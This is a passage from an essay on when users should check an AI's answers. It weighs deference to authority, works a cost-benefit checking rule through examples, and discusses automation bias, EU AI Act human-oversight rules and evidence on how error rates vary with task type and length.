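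Suppose a group's leader predicts that the world will end on a certain day. When it doesn't, the leader explains why it will end in twelve months instead. Simpson and Handfield think a member should now see that the leader's claims don't make sense, even without understanding the astronomy, and though the leader's markers of expertise haven't changed.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that people do not defer uncritically. They automatically assess whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether the claim is plausible, much as Sperber and colleagues describe. But Levy rejects the rule that people should heavily discount experts who seem to be making excuses. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of making excuses when the scientists say "climate change" instead of "global warming". Novices who think they have caught an expert out have usually made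 a mistake themselves, so Levy recommends that they consult other experts before concluding anything. In Levy's view, people should dissent mainly in the narrow fields they know well.

Simpson and Handfield are right that people need some way to stop trusting a bad authority, and Levy grants this in reply. They still disagree, largely about how well ordinary people already do it.

Both sides are writing about human authorities, and the problem is harder with chatbots. A professor's title is informative because most people don't have one. A chatbot writes with the same fluency and confidence about customs codes, liver enzymes and poetry, so users can learn little from its manner about which answers to trust. Levy proposes improving the information people receive so that the signs of reliability match actual reliability. For a chatbot, that would mean sounding sure only when it is likely to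 be right.

Levy's advice about dissent also fits the checking rule. In a field the user knows well, *d* is high and *f* is low. But a novice who argues with a chatbot about chemistry has a low *d* and probably a high *f*, and would do better to look the answer up.

The dispute also bears on whether quick acceptance can be rational. In *Bad Beliefs*, a reply to Levy with the same title as his book, Gadsby describes the deference that Levy defends as automatic but rational. Gadsby doubts that the processes behind bad beliefs are wholly rational and thinks many of them are better described as arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. On Levy's view at least, a Type 1 process can respond properly to evidence, so a user who accepts an answer without deliberating is not necessarily unreasonable.

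The checking rule leaves out the effects on a group. Simpson and Handfield argue that a community tends to stagnate if everyone defers, and wastes effort if everyone investigates everything, so a healthy one needs some deference and some investigation. If a million people rely on the same AI, a user who finds and reports an error may help the rest, so a check can be worth making even when the benefit to that user alone wouldn't justify it.

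### Understanding and responsibility

Sometimes a right answer isn't enough. A student who copies a correct proof has the right answer but can't explain why the theorem is true or adapt the proof to a new problem. To understand something, a person has to see how the reasons support the conclusion, and nobody else can do that for them. If *u* is the value of what the user learns by working through an answer, checking pays when

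*L*[*qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*] + *u* > *c*

For the cook, *u* is close to zero, but for homework it may matter more than everything else in the formula. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice but worse on the exam.

*Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* (2025) argues that people can conduct their own inquiries and still defer to authorities for knowledge they can't acquire themselves. Nobody has time to understand everything, so people have to choose which subjects to work through themselves.

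Professionals have a further reason to keep reasoning, because skills fade without practice. Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to an AI will lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. People who stop checking because it isn't worth the trouble may later be unable to check well, which would make their checks less valuable. In the customs example with *q* = 0.25, a check is worth $110 if it corrects half of the errors but $35 if it corrects a fifth. Lange thinks that weighing the AI's verdict against their own reasons would keep experts in practice. It might, but experts who defer by default and seldom find a reason not to would get little practice.

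Responsibility is a separate issue from skill. If a bank refuses Omar a loan, he can reasonably expect someone there to explain why, and a clerk who only knows that the software refused him can't do so. Still, people can take responsibility for a decision without redoing all the work behind it. A doctor doesn't repeat the laboratory's blood test, but is responsible for using a competent laboratory and for noticing when a result makes no sense for the patient. The doctor has to think about when to rely on the test, but doesn't have to reason through every result.

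### What if nobody knows how often the AI is wrong?

The checking rule needs a value for *q*, and users seldom have one. An average over all kinds of question can also mislead. Suppose the shopkeeper's AI does well on routine shipments and badly on unusual ones:

| Shipments | Share of questions | AI wrong | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2% | −$10 |
| Unusual | 10% | 30% | $136 |
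| All together | 100% | 4.8% | $5 |

A shopkeeper who knows only the average will skip a $20 check every time, including the times when it is worth $136.

Error rates do vary this much in practice. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for AI agents in its own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). These failure rates aren't quite values of *q*, since some failures, such as a program crashing, are obvious without a check.

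Checking would be less useful if the errors fell mostly where users can't recognise them. If the shopkeeper could correct only 5% of the AI's errors on unusual shipments, checking one of those shipments would be worth $1 instead of $136. Looking harder wouldn't help, though paying a customs specialist might.

Some evidence suggests that AI is weakest where answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found models weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as in much of coding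 and mathematics, but find this harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

Users can estimate *q* by checking a sample. If 60 answers of the same kind all prove right, the error rate is probably below 5%, because an AI wrong 5% of the time would produce such a run less than once in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But if the user's checks catch only half of the errors, an AI wrong 10% of the time is just as likely to appear to get all 60 right. The sample also goes out of date when the company changes the model or the user starts asking about something else. Because a new user's first checks also show how much checking the AI needs, they are worth more than the rule implies.

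### The reviewer who always agrees

Accepting an AI's answer without checking can be reasonable for someone who just wants the right answer but pointless for someone whose job is to catch errors. Suppose a bank's AI gets 50 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong, and the bank appoints someone to review them. A reviewer who approves everything leaves all 50 errors in place, even if they have good reasons to trust the AI. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly reverses one in 50 of the correct decisions leaves 25 errors and adds 19, for a total of 44. If they wrongly reversed only one in 500, the total would be about 27.

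A useful reviewer therefore has to be selective, and probably needs information that the AI lacks, such as what the applicant says in a phone call. The bank could find out how selective its reviewers are by planting errors among the cases. Counting how often they overrule the AI wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer could overrule it only when it was right.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets human overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

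Reviewers need awareness and authority, but having both doesn't guarantee that they catch errors. A loan officer who understands automation bias may still be unable to see what is wrong with a credit score. The officer might also respond to a warning about this bias by rejecting more decisions, whether right or wrong, which raises *f* along with *d*.

The article is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch three-quarters, but they catch none if the first person simply trusts the software and the second trusts the first.

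None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification and some uses in courts. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

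### Do better models need less checking?

If an AI makes fewer mistakes on the same task, checking becomes less worthwhile. In the customs example, when *q* falls from 25% to 5%, the value of a check drops from $110 to $6. But people also give better models longer tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of its results, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

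This progress is very fast, but a model fails half the time on tasks of the length that the measure reports, so users who want more reliable work have to assign shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday research is messier than a benchmark, so a good benchmark score may lead users to set *q* too low.

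Long jobs also give errors more chances to occur. If each step of a job goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the AI doesn't correct its own mistakes, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error per step | 10% | 63% |
| 0.2% error per step | 2% | 18% |

If a new AI is one-fifth as likely as an older one to make a mistake at each step, it is still more likely to make a mistake in a 100-step job than the older one is in a 10-step job. Models correct some of their own mistakes, so the actual error rates should be lower.

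Checking costs more too. Suppose a consultant gives an AI a week's analysis, in which a mistake would cost $20,000. The AI gets 15% of such jobs wrong, and a review takes a day and costs $2,000. With the same *d* and *f* as before, the review is worth only

20,000 × (0.075 − 0.017) = $1,160

so it doesn't pay. But accepting the analysis unchecked costs the consultant $3,000 on average. The rule shows only that this particular review is a bad buy, and the consultant may still be wrong to use the AI for the job at all.

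The review would be worth its cost if the consultant could get the same result for $500, perhaps because the AI showed where each figure came from. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that people are also more likely to catch mistakes when checking takes less effort. The consultant could also review the work in stages, so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the later work that depends on it.

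People still do much of this work even where AI is most advanced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that take on increasingly complex research tasks and succeed more often, while people judge which ideas and results to pursue. Those judgements are hard to replace with an automatic test. But a user can often test code in seconds, and then it is worth checking even if errors are rare.
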